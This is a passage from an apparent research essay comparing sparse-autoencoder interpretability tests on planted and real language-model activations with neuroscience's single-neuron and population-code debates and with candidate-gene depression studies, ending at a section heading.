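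The chip also ran only three games, and the simulation was too slow for anyone to play them. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. But they argue that neuroscientists are in a similar position, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention and several senses at once, among other things.

The test also couldn't show which methods were better, because none of them passed. And "a satisfying understanding" is a matter of judgement. Researchers who test SAEs can improve on both points by counting how many of the right answers an SAE finds.

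### Planting 3,200 features

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activation vectors from features they chose. Each of the 3,200 features has a random direction, and about 20 are active at a time. Each vector has 100 numbers and is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The linear representation hypothesis and superposition are both true of this data by construction, so an SAE's failure can't be explained by either being false. The researchers also gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data, which nobody could do for a real model.

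The researchers tested four SAE designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, while BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, which encourages the smallest one to hold the most general features. They scored reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the SAE accounts for, and recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest one in the dictionary.

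When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found directions with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the more realistic data, feature frequencies had a heavy tail, with the most common features active about once in 16 inputs and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features.

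Differences in how often features occur explain part of the gap between reconstruction and recovery. In this data, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 60 per cent of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of a typical vector without having learned the other features.

That doesn't explain the result on data in which all features were equally common, where the likely reason is that 3,200 directions are a lot for a 100-dimensional space. Even if the directions are random, the closest one to any given vector will usually have a cosine of about 0.35 with it. By a rough calculation, 20 well-chosen directions could account for about nine-tenths of the vector's squared length, even if none was a true feature. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is right.

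Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted features that behave more like concepts in language. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97.

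So simple probes also beat SAEs where every feature is a direction, the same result that disappointed SAE researchers on practical tasks. These SAEs had only 4,096 latents, too few to represent all 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately, because they think SAEs for real models are always too small as well. But Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had enough latents and still failed.

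The general finding that SAEs miss many planted features is much more reliable than any ranking of SAE designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka recovered features better than the four other designs they tried, which did not include plain TopK. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own set of four designs on the same benchmark, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The two groups used different training settings and different ways of matching learned directions to true ones. Shi and colleagues warn that recovery percentages depend on the matching rule, and that such a test establishes recovery only for the kind of data it used.

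### Random parts and good scores

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test on real activation vectors, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They couldn't count true features there, so they checked whether the usual scores can tell a trained SAE from one that is partly random. They trained three handicapped versions:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary's directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns.
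- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

In the interpretability test, one language model described a latent and another used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the best handicapped version 0.87. In the probing test, a classifier had to detect a concept from a single latent. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the handicapped version 0.69. The editing test changed latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the handicapped version 0.73.

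The handicapped scores for probing and editing come from different versions. These are the averages over three training runs for BatchTopK, with a target of 160 active latents:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent (0.5 is guessing) | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
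| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the handicapped versions in all 30 comparisons, which covered two SAE designs, three model layers and five kinds of handicap. They also did significantly better on probing with one latent in 21 of 30 comparisons and on editing in 20 of 30.

Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its good scores on these two tests aren't very surprising. The version with a frozen encoder is the fairer comparison, and only about 30 per cent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Its probing score is more worrying, because it beat guessing by 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE, using activation patterns that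 came from random weights. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (any direction perpendicular to it).

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical overlap of about 0.02. Training can therefore use the second part to give a latent an overlap of 0.6 with almost any feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, but a latent doesn't have to match a feature exactly to be useful for editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68. Even that limit allows an overlap of 0.31, about fifteen times the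 typical overlap of a random direction.

Outside layer 12, the editing test could barely distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the handicapped versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that a good score on these tests doesn't establish that an SAE has found a model's features, since a partly random SAE can score nearly as well. It doesn't settle whether the trained SAEs found them, because an insensitive test can give a good dictionary and a mediocre one nearly the same score. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

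Data with known features can also show how well each test separates better SAEs from worse ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* applies artificial versions of three standard tests to 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data, and to a perfect "oracle" that returns the true features. Probing ranked the SAEs reasonably well, but its scores were bunched near the top. On the simplest tasks, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The second test, which measures whether an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier, ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 SAEs. The third measures whether removing latents damages one concept and spares related ones. At its usual setting, its scores had no correlation with the quality of the SAEs' directions.

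The same audit measured how much scores vary when only the test's random seed changes. For probing with one latent, two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful, and the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that. The newer version of the test, which uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of five, can detect a difference of 0.004. Rerunning the frozen versions on it would be an easy way to measure how much training adds.

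### Whether the encoder is to blame

One possible reason SAEs fail on planted data is that the encoder has to read every feature in a single step. In the example of three directions 120 degrees apart, when two features are active at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5.

Sparse coding, an older method from vision research, uses the same kind of dictionary and loss as an SAE, including the penalty, but finds the best code for each activation vector separately, over several rounds. In the example, it subtracts 0.5 of each direction from the vector and reads what is left, which adds 0.25 to each strength. Later rounds add 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, so both strengths approach the correct value of 1, apart from a little shrinkage due to the penalty.

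An SAE cannot do this in one step, whatever its encoder weights. If at most two of the three features are active together, the first is active for every vector within 120 degrees of its direction on either side, a range of 240 degrees. A weighted sum with a threshold is positive only on one side of a straight line, which covers at most 180 degrees, so the encoder must miss the feature for some vectors where it is active. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this result. Whenever two or more features can be active at once in a space with fewer dimensions than features, a one-step encoder makes errors, even if another method could recover the correct code exactly. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because an SAE learns one encoder in training and reuses it instead of solving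 the problem separately for each input.

Sparse coding has a guarantee that SAEs lack, provided that it has the true dictionary and that the dictionary keeps different codes apart. A standard way to state the second condition is

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for some small δ and every code h with at most 2k active entries, where the columns of W are the dictionary's directions. The number is 2k because two codes with k active entries each can differ in 2k places. If W roughly preserves the length of every such difference, two different codes can't produce the same activation vector. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability if the layer is wide enough.

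In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that the dictionary was a bigger problem for SAEs than the encoder. They planted up to 10,000 features and tested whether each method could detect when one of them, the target, was above half strength. In the training data, the target occurred only alongside features from one half of the list, and in the test data only alongside features from the other half. A method would therefore fail if it had learned to rely on the features that accompanied the target in training.

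With the true dictionary, sparse coding gave about 97 per cent correct answers on the new combinations at every size, so the task was solvable. Replacing only an SAE's encoder with sparse coding, while keeping the dictionary the SAE had learned, made no meaningful difference. Many of the directions in that dictionary were badly wrong, and a better encoder doesn't help much when the directions are wrong.

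The encoder may still do harm indirectly, because an SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together, and the dictionary has to adapt to the codes the encoder produces. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results with classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes and improving the directions, are consistent with this. With up to 500 features, the method learned a good dictionary and beat a linear probe on the new combinations, by 0.92 to 0.83. But with 5,000 features it failed too, and its directions had an average similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. Since this method has no one-step encoder, the encoder can't be the whole explanation, and learning thousands of overlapping directions from unlabelled data is hard in itself.

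A more powerful encoder can make recovery of the known features worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. It gave the best reconstructions on their benchmark but recovered the features poorly. When they put the same features into fewer dimensions, it explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They conclude that the method was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. When an encoder can reconstruct vectors from almost any dictionary, the training loss does less to favor the correct one.

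The loss is part of the problem because it rewards rebuilding the activation vector, not finding the features that produced it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues show mathematically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that these goals coincide when features are extremely sparse but generally diverge otherwise. When they diverge, some features come out too weak and others vanish. They propose giving less weight in the loss to the entries of the activation vector that mix many features.

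Classical methods have so far brought modest gains on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8 per cent, an ordinary linear probe 95.6 and a TopK SAE 94.6. They expect sparse coding to have its main advantage on new combinations of concepts, but this test contained none because no public benchmark provides them.

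### From planted features to real models

Tests with planted features show that SAEs can fail even when the representation hypothesis holds perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that people often respond to SAEs' failures on language models by suggesting that the hypothesis doesn't quite hold. That may be true, but such failures are weak evidence against linear features or superposition. Saying that the network has the wrong kind of features doesn't excuse SAEs either, unless they can first find the right kind in artificial data.

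A method's failure on planted data counts against it only if the features could have been recovered. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, recovery improved sharply once the width reached about 2k·ln(m/k), where m is the number of features and k the number active at once. For 3,200 features with 20 active, that is about 200 dimensions, twice as many as Korznikov and colleagues used. TopK's near-perfect result shows that recovery was possible when all features were equally common. Nobody has shown this for the heavy-tailed data, so the 7 to 9 per cent figures might partly reflect a task that was too hard. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because their features were uncorrelated. Correlations would make recovery harder, but a real layer may also have fewer active features relative to its width, which would make it easier. If Gemma-2-2B had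 73,728 features with 160 active, the same formula would give about 2,000 dimensions, and the model has 2,304.

Success on planted data is less informative than failure. TopK did far better than the other designs on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but on Gemma-2-2B its handicapped versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound for this reason. They don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly these are correlated, and real features may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate.

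Researchers can at least vary the features they plant. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a test in which the known features are circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes instead of single directions. TopK SAEs captured the small subspaces containing these shapes best at an intermediate level of sparsity. At other levels, the researchers could still recover the shapes by analysing the latents afterwards. An SAE might therefore contain information about a curved feature even if no single latent represents it, and an auditor who inspected latents one at a time would miss the feature.

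A test closer to real use would be to add a few known directions, some common and some very rare, to a language model's activation vectors, train an SAE on the result, and count how many of those directions it recovers. Physicists check their detectors similarly, by secretly adding fake signals to real data. The added features would be linear by design, so the test wouldn't show how the model represents its own concepts. But an auditor could use it to learn how rare a feature can be before an SAE trained on that model misses it.

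## Neuroscience's focus on the single neuron

Neuroscientists can't plant known features in a living brain to check whether their methods find them. For much of the twentieth century they could also observe very little of a brain's activity, because an electrode usually recorded only one cell or a few neighbouring ones. They therefore focused on explaining the single neuron, and by 1972 there was a theory of perception based on it. Neuroscientists later turned to studying whole populations of neurons, much as interpretability researchers turned from neurons to directions after 2022.

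### One cell at a time

In the 1950s David Hubel developed a tungsten microelectrode that could record the electrical pulses, or spikes, of individual cells in a cat's brain. In 1958 he and Torsten Wiesel began using it to study the visual cortex. They showed the cats small spots of light, because cells in the retina respond well to spots, but for about a month the cortical cells mostly did not respond.

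Hubel (1981), in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, describes the cell that changed this. He and Wiesel recorded it for nine hours and made no progress for the first three or four. Then it fired rapidly as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot. It responded to lines within a narrow range of angles.

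Hubel and Wiesel then described a sequence of cell types. A simple cell responds to a line at a particular angle and position, while a complex cell responds to a line at the right angle anywhere in a small region. A complex cell could do this by combining signals from simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions. Hubel and Wiesel called cells that prefer short lines hypercomplex and thought they were the next step in the sequence, until another researcher found the same preference in cells that were otherwise simple.

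If each stage combines signals from the one before, cells further along might respond to faces or whole objects. Recording one cell at a time was a good way to look for such cells, but it revealed little about how typical they were. Hubel recalls many cells that he couldn't influence at all, and says that he and Wiesel first wrote up "the cells we thought we could understand". In one early session they recorded three cells at once, and all three responded most strongly to the same angle. Nobody present recognised this as a clue that the cortex groups its cells by orientation.

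In 1972 the British vision researcher Horace Barlow turned such findings into a general theory. "Neuron doctrine" had until then meant the anatomical discovery that the brain consists of separate cells, for which *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* gives much of the credit to a tool, the Golgi stain. Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, extended the term to perception with five claims that he called speculative dogmas:

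- The right level for explaining the nervous system is cells and their interactions.
- The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
- Development and experience match each neuron's trigger feature, the thing that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the senses.
- Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as a word does.
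- Rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

The fourth dogma is the boldest, and it resembles an idea that was already a joke. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces the joke to Jerry Lettvin of MIT. Around 1969, he told his students about a surgeon who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a person's mother and removes them from a patient. The patient afterwards remembers a red dress walking around the house but not who wore it, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967.

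A grandmother cell is a neuron that represents your grandmother on its own. A brain could have thousands of these cells for the same grandmother, so losing one would do no harm. In the opposite scheme, a population code, every cell responds a little differently to many faces, and only the pattern across cells identifies your grandmother. Barlow took a position in between. He thought one cell couldn't represent all the aspects of a percept and proposed that a small number would do it together.

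### Cells for people, cells for directions

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports striking evidence for highly selective cells. It studied eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Each patient saw about 94 pictures of people, landmarks, animals and objects, and in a later session saw several views of whatever a cell had responded to.

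Over 21 of these later sessions they recorded 993 units, some single neurons and others small groups that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and a responsive unit responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures on average. Fifty-one responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing. One fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and barely fired for the other 80 pictures. Another, in a different patient, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which have no simple visual feature in common.

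The researchers denied that they had found cells that each code for only one thing. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things, and the team could test only a tiny share of what a patient might recognise. They also pointed out that finding any pictures that triggered a cell in so short a time suggests that each cell responds to more than one person or thing.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and each unit responds to exactly one. A set of 94 pictures then has about a 1 per cent chance of including the right one for a given unit, so researchers recording 47 units per session should find a responsive one in fewer than half of sessions. They actually found an average of about six per session. Choosing pictures to suit the patient and recording units that contained several neurons must explain part of the excess,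 but probably not all of it.

The labels were provisional too. According to Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain*, the "Jennifer Aniston" cell was responding to her character in the television series *Friends*, not to Aniston herself. The cells are also in a part of the brain associated with memory, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who lose parts of it on both sides can generally still perceive images. So the cells fit Barlow's description of a high-level neuron, but perception doesn't seem to depend on them.

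In the motor cortex, the best-known result favours a population code. Georgopoulos (1986) and two colleagues trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others arranged around it in three dimensions. Of 282 neurons related to arm movement, 224 followed this rule:

firing rate = b + k·cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, and b and k are constants for each cell. For one cell, b was about 17.4 spikes per second and k was about 17.3. It fired about 35 times a second for movements in its preferred direction, 26 times for movements 60 degrees away, and hardly at all for movements in the opposite direction. Since many different movements lie 60 degrees from the preferred one, a rate of 26 isn't enough to identify the movement.

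Together the cells were much more informative. The researchers drew an arrow for each of the 224 cells along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the firing rate minus b, and reversed the arrow if that value was negative. The sum of the arrows, which they called the population vector, pointed on average within 15.8 degrees of the actual movement. With only 12 cells from a second monkey, the error was 30.4 degrees. Twelve cells drawn at random from the first monkey did about equally well, so the accuracy did not depend on a small group of specialized cells.

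Each coordinate of the population vector is a weighted sum of firing rates, so the vector is a linear readout and has the same weakness as a linear probe. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, note that the firing of motor neurons also varies with speed, muscle force and the turning force at joints. A linear readout can recover direction from such cells even if direction isn't what they represent.

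The choice of which cells to report can favour either side. Booth and Rolls (1998) used a test that depends less on that choice. They measured how much information the cells provide about an object as more cells are added. If the information rises in proportion to the number of cells, each cell contributes independent information and the code is distributed.

### Neurons that mix on purpose

Each cell in a population code could still track just one variable, but cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and following rules, often track more than one. According to Medical Xpress (2024), about 30 per cent of them seemed to take part when animals sorted images into categories. Sceptics dismissed the idea that the brain would devote so many cells to one task. Earl Miller and John Duncan answered that the same cells could also take part in many other tasks.

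In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Miller, Stefano Fusi and others showed what the brain might gain from this. Suppose an animal has to press a lever for a red light under one rule and for a green light under another. Let a be 1 for red and 0 for green, and let b be 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The animal should press when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of a and b with a threshold picks out those two cases, and a cell that responds to a + b adds nothing new. But if some cell responds to the product ab, a later neuron can compute

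a + b − 2ab,

which is 1 in the two cases where the animal should press and 0 in the other two.

Researchers call a cell like the one for ab nonlinearly mixed. With cells for a and b alone, the four situations are points in a plane. Adding the product cell moves one point out of that plane. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that, in general, nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions the situations occupy, and the number of ways a linear readout can divide them up grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues found such mixing in neurons of monkeys doing a memory task. The number of dimensions fell on trials when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the brain uses these dimensions, though a lapse of attention could cause both the drop and the mistakes.

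This explanation for mixed neurons doesn't depend on a shortage of neurons. Nonlinear mixing makes combinations available to later neurons, so unlike superposition, it could persist however large the network was. A tool that separated a mixed neuron into a and b would lose their product, which is the useful part, unless its dictionary had another entry for the combination.

### Sparse coding, from photographs to language models

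Barlow's second dogma influenced AI for longer than his fourth. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field built it into a sparse coding model whose loss, like an SAE's, penalises both reconstruction error and activity. They trained the model on small patches from photographs of natural scenes, and it learned a dictionary of small patterns of light and dark, each represented by a model neuron.

The learned patterns were short stripes and edges, each with its own position, angle and width, and they resembled what Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells respond to. The loss has no term for edges, so the result suggested that simple cells respond to edges because edges are an efficient set of parts for describing natural scenes.

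Neuroscientists had known about orientation-selective cells for decades, so this was more an explanation than a prediction. Bell and Sejnowski soon offered another explanation, obtaining similar patterns by looking for statistically independent parts. The model's riskier predictions were that real neurons would seldom be active during natural vision and that cells with overlapping patterns would compete to account for the same edge. In 2000, Vinje and Gallant found evidence for the first prediction. Neurons in monkeys' visual cortex responded more sparsely when more of a natural scene surrounded the part they respond to. This result doesn't establish that the cortex minimises this loss.

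*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes how sparse coding reached language models through word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words. In 2012 Murphy and colleagues applied a version of sparse coding to word vectors. To test the result, they showed people the top words for one dimension plus one word that didn't belong, and asked them to find it. People did so with 46 per cent precision for ordinary dimensions and 92 per cent for sparse ones. By 2017 others had replaced the search for each code with a trained encoder, which made the method a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the language model BERT, and SAEs for transformers followed in 2023.

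Olshausen and Field ran their method on photographs and could compare the results with other people's recordings of cells, which was an important check. Interpretability researchers run the method on a network's own activations and have no such recordings to compare with.

### What simultaneous recording changed

Georgopoulos and his colleagues had recorded their neurons separately and combined the recordings afterwards. This was enough to show that the cells jointly carried information about direction. To test whether the cells varied together during a single reach, or whether anything could use the combined signal in real time, researchers needed electrodes that could record many cells at once.

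In 2002 Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz used the population vector to turn monkeys' brain activity into movement in a virtual space. According to the University of Washington course slides *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, they recorded about 18 cells with an implanted array and converted the activity into movement towards targets. The monkeys could see the result and correct it. Cells changed their tuning during the experiment, so the decoder had to keep adjusting. The decoder's success showed that the population vector was useful, but it was weak evidence that the motor cortex normally computes one, because the monkeys could learn to operate the decoder they were given.

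Recording many neurons at once also let researchers check whether cells fall into types instead of assuming that they do. Vaccari and colleagues describe a study in which Harvey and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex (an area that links the senses to action) of mice navigating a maze. The neurons did not fall into classes, and information about the task passed along a sequence of neurons during each trial. When Raposo and colleagues had rats judge the rate of flashes or clicks, they found few neurons that tracked only the choice or only the type of stimulus, yet a linear classifier could easily decode both from the population.

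Researchers have since come to start more often from population codes, especially for areas beyond early sensory ones. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) presents nonlinear mixing as a known property of prefrontal cells, but findings differ on how much cells mix information. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found some prefrontal neurons that responded only to number or only to the decision, and others that mixed them. In a paralysed patient, Zhang and colleagues found separate groups of cells for the hand and the shoulder, with other information mixed at random within each group. *Cellular computation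 and cognition* (2023) argues that individual cells compute and remember far more than standard network models allow.

The population view is also hard to refute. Vaccari and colleagues suggest that some apparently selective neurons are mixed neurons that nobody has tested on enough tasks. This is reasonable, but a supporter could say it of any selective neuron. Vaccari and colleagues also admit that "feature" is vague, and new instruments didn't settle what counts as one. A neuron that tracks an animal's position combines two coordinates but counts as selective, while one that combines position with context counts as mixed, largely because people have a single word for position.

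### Neurons and directions in artificial networks

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks. Searching for the texts that most excite a neuron is Hubel and Wiesel's method, applied to text instead of light. Sharkey finds it curious that polysemantic neurons caused a crisis in interpretability when neuroscientists already widely accepted mixed selectivity. But he doubts that knowing this literature would have saved the field a huge amount of time.

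When interpretability researchers moved from neurons to directions as their unit, they kept most of Barlow's doctrine. An ideal SAE latent is rarely active, represents something about as complex as a word, and activates more strongly when that thing is more clearly present, which is close to Barlow's description of a high-level neuron. Cammarata, who argued in 2026 for going back to neurons, also keeps most of the doctrine. Neither change of unit tests whether a network's computation consists of separate, nameable parts, which proponents of stronger versions of the population view deny.

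Neuroscientists found highly selective cells in memory areas, broad tuning in the motor cortex and a mixture in the prefrontal cortex, so neither the neuron nor the direction is the better unit of analysis everywhere in the brain. The better unit could plausibly also differ between a transformer's MLP neurons and its residual stream.

The comparison between brains and artificial networks is weakest on how much researchers can observe and change. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units from brains with tens of billions of neurons, in places that doctors had chosen for medical reasons. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, repeat an input exactly, and change one number and restore it. They can count selective neurons instead of estimating from a sample, and compare them with random directions, as Tigges and colleagues did. Neuroscience's slow progress on these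 questions is therefore a poor guide to how long interpretability will need.

In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai notes that for several years researchers have had intelligent systems that are easy to experiment on. He takes their limited progress as weak evidence that the inherited framework is wrong. Sharkey agrees that the framework may be wrong, but expects that a better one could be close to current ideas. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study supports Shai's worry, since they had complete access to a chip and the standard methods still failed.

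Interpretability researchers can access every unit in a model, but they can't test every input. Even the billions of words they can run through it are a tiny fraction of what users might type, so a neuron or latent that looks selective may be as under-tested as the cells that Vaccari and colleagues describe.

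## Candidate genes for depression

In the 1990s psychiatric geneticists adopted the hypothesis that a few known gene variants have large effects on a person's risk of depression. Researchers published thousands of studies of these genes, and most of the associations they reported now look like false positives. The hypothesis did much worse than Barlow's theory of perception, which fitted some parts of the brain but not others.

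### A plausible gene

Twin studies attribute about 37 per cent of the variation in depression risk to genetic differences. In the 1990s, measuring variants across the whole genome cost too much, so researchers used the candidate-gene method. They chose a gene for biological reasons, picked a common variant of it, and tested whether people with depression carried that variant more often than other people.

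The favourite candidate was 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that affects how active the serotonin transporter gene is. The transporter carries serotonin back into neurons, and common antidepressants block it. 5-HTTLPR comes in a long and a short version, and the short version makes the gene less active. Some early studies found an association between 5-HTTLPR and depression, but others did not.

In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues proposed that the short version matters only under stress, which would explain the conflict. They analysed 847 people from a group that researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, had followed since early childhood. Among those who had four or more stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, people with a short version were more likely to have been depressed recently (33 per cent) than people with two long versions (17 per cent). The gene had no significant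 effect on its own.

The second of those groups had only 29 members, so 17 per cent means five people. For diagnosed depression, the p-value of the interaction (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The interaction was below the threshold for self-reported symptoms and some other outcomes. The team also checked that the interaction did not "predict" depression that occurred before the stressful events, and they warned that others should replicate the result before clinical uses were discussed.

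### Studies built on the interaction

Border, Johnson and colleagues reported in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) that the 2003 paper had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018. They found that 38 per cent of candidate-gene studies of depression had examined 5-HTTLPR.

Brain imaging seemed to supply a mechanism. A study of 28 people had linked the short version of the gene to a stronger response in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. Supporters of such studies argued that genes should affect brain activity more than they affect a diagnosis, because brain activity is biologically closer to the genes. *Candidate and non-candidate genes in behavior genetics* argues that this assumption is unproven and that a common variant is likely to explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in such a measure. A study of 28 people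 would detect an effect that small only about 8 per cent of the time. Yet in a review of the field, Caspi and colleagues (2010) counted the imaging work among the evidence that genes make some people more sensitive to stress.

Treatment researchers also built on the variant. Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019) lists studies of how well carriers responded to particular antidepressants, a meta-analysis of 15 such studies with a p-value of 0.0001, and a cost-effectiveness analysis that favoured testing patients' genes before treatment. In research on therapy for anxious children, the recovery rate at follow-up was about 20 percentage points higher among those with two short versions. *Non-replication of the association between 5HTTLPR and response to psychological therapy* describes the same group's attempt to repeat this with 829 children, in which the effect was much smaller and not significant.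 Combining the old and new data still gave one significant result, but the combined data include the first estimate, which was probably inflated.

### How small studies produce false positives

Border and colleagues cite a large 2018 study in which the strongest single association with depression had an odds ratio of 1.044, meaning that one copy of the variant changed the odds of depression by 4.4 per cent. Detecting an effect of this size 80 per cent of the time would take roughly 34,100 people. They also cite a review of 103 studies of interactions between genes and environments, in which the median sample was 345 people.

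To pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors in 80 per cent of studies, an effect has to average 2.8 standard errors. That number grows with the square root of the sample size, so with 345 people it is

2.8 × √(345 / 34,100) = 0.28.

A study of this size would get a significant result about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if the variant had no effect. To be significant, the estimate would have to reach an odds ratio of roughly 1.35, about seven times the true effect. About a fifth of the significant results would point in the wrong direction.

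Now suppose researchers test 1,000 variants, of which 100 have a true effect this large and 900 have none. They can also choose between analyses, because, as *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* explains, there are often several ways to define the genetic factor, the environment and the outcome. If they run ten independent analyses of a variant with no effect, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

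| People per study | Analyses per study | True effects reported (of 100) | False effects reported (of 900) | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 1 | 6 | 45 | 88% |
| 345 | 10 | 46 | 361 | 89% |
| 34,100 | 1 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 34,100 | 10 | 100 | 361 | 78% |

In small studies, trying more analyses hardly changes the share of false results, but it produces eight times as many positive results to publish. Large samples help much less if researchers can still choose among analyses. In practice, ten analyses of the same data would overlap, so the true figures would be somewhat lower. On the other hand, the assumption that 100 of the variants match the strongest known association is generous, and interactions are usually harder to detect than direct effects.

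The published record looks much like this. In the review of 103 studies, 96 per cent of new findings were significant but only 27 per cent of attempted replications were, and the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. With one analysis per study, chance alone would make 5 per cent of replications significant. Six independent analyses per study would be enough to raise that to 27 per cent without any true effect, and so would selective publication.

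### Pooling the data

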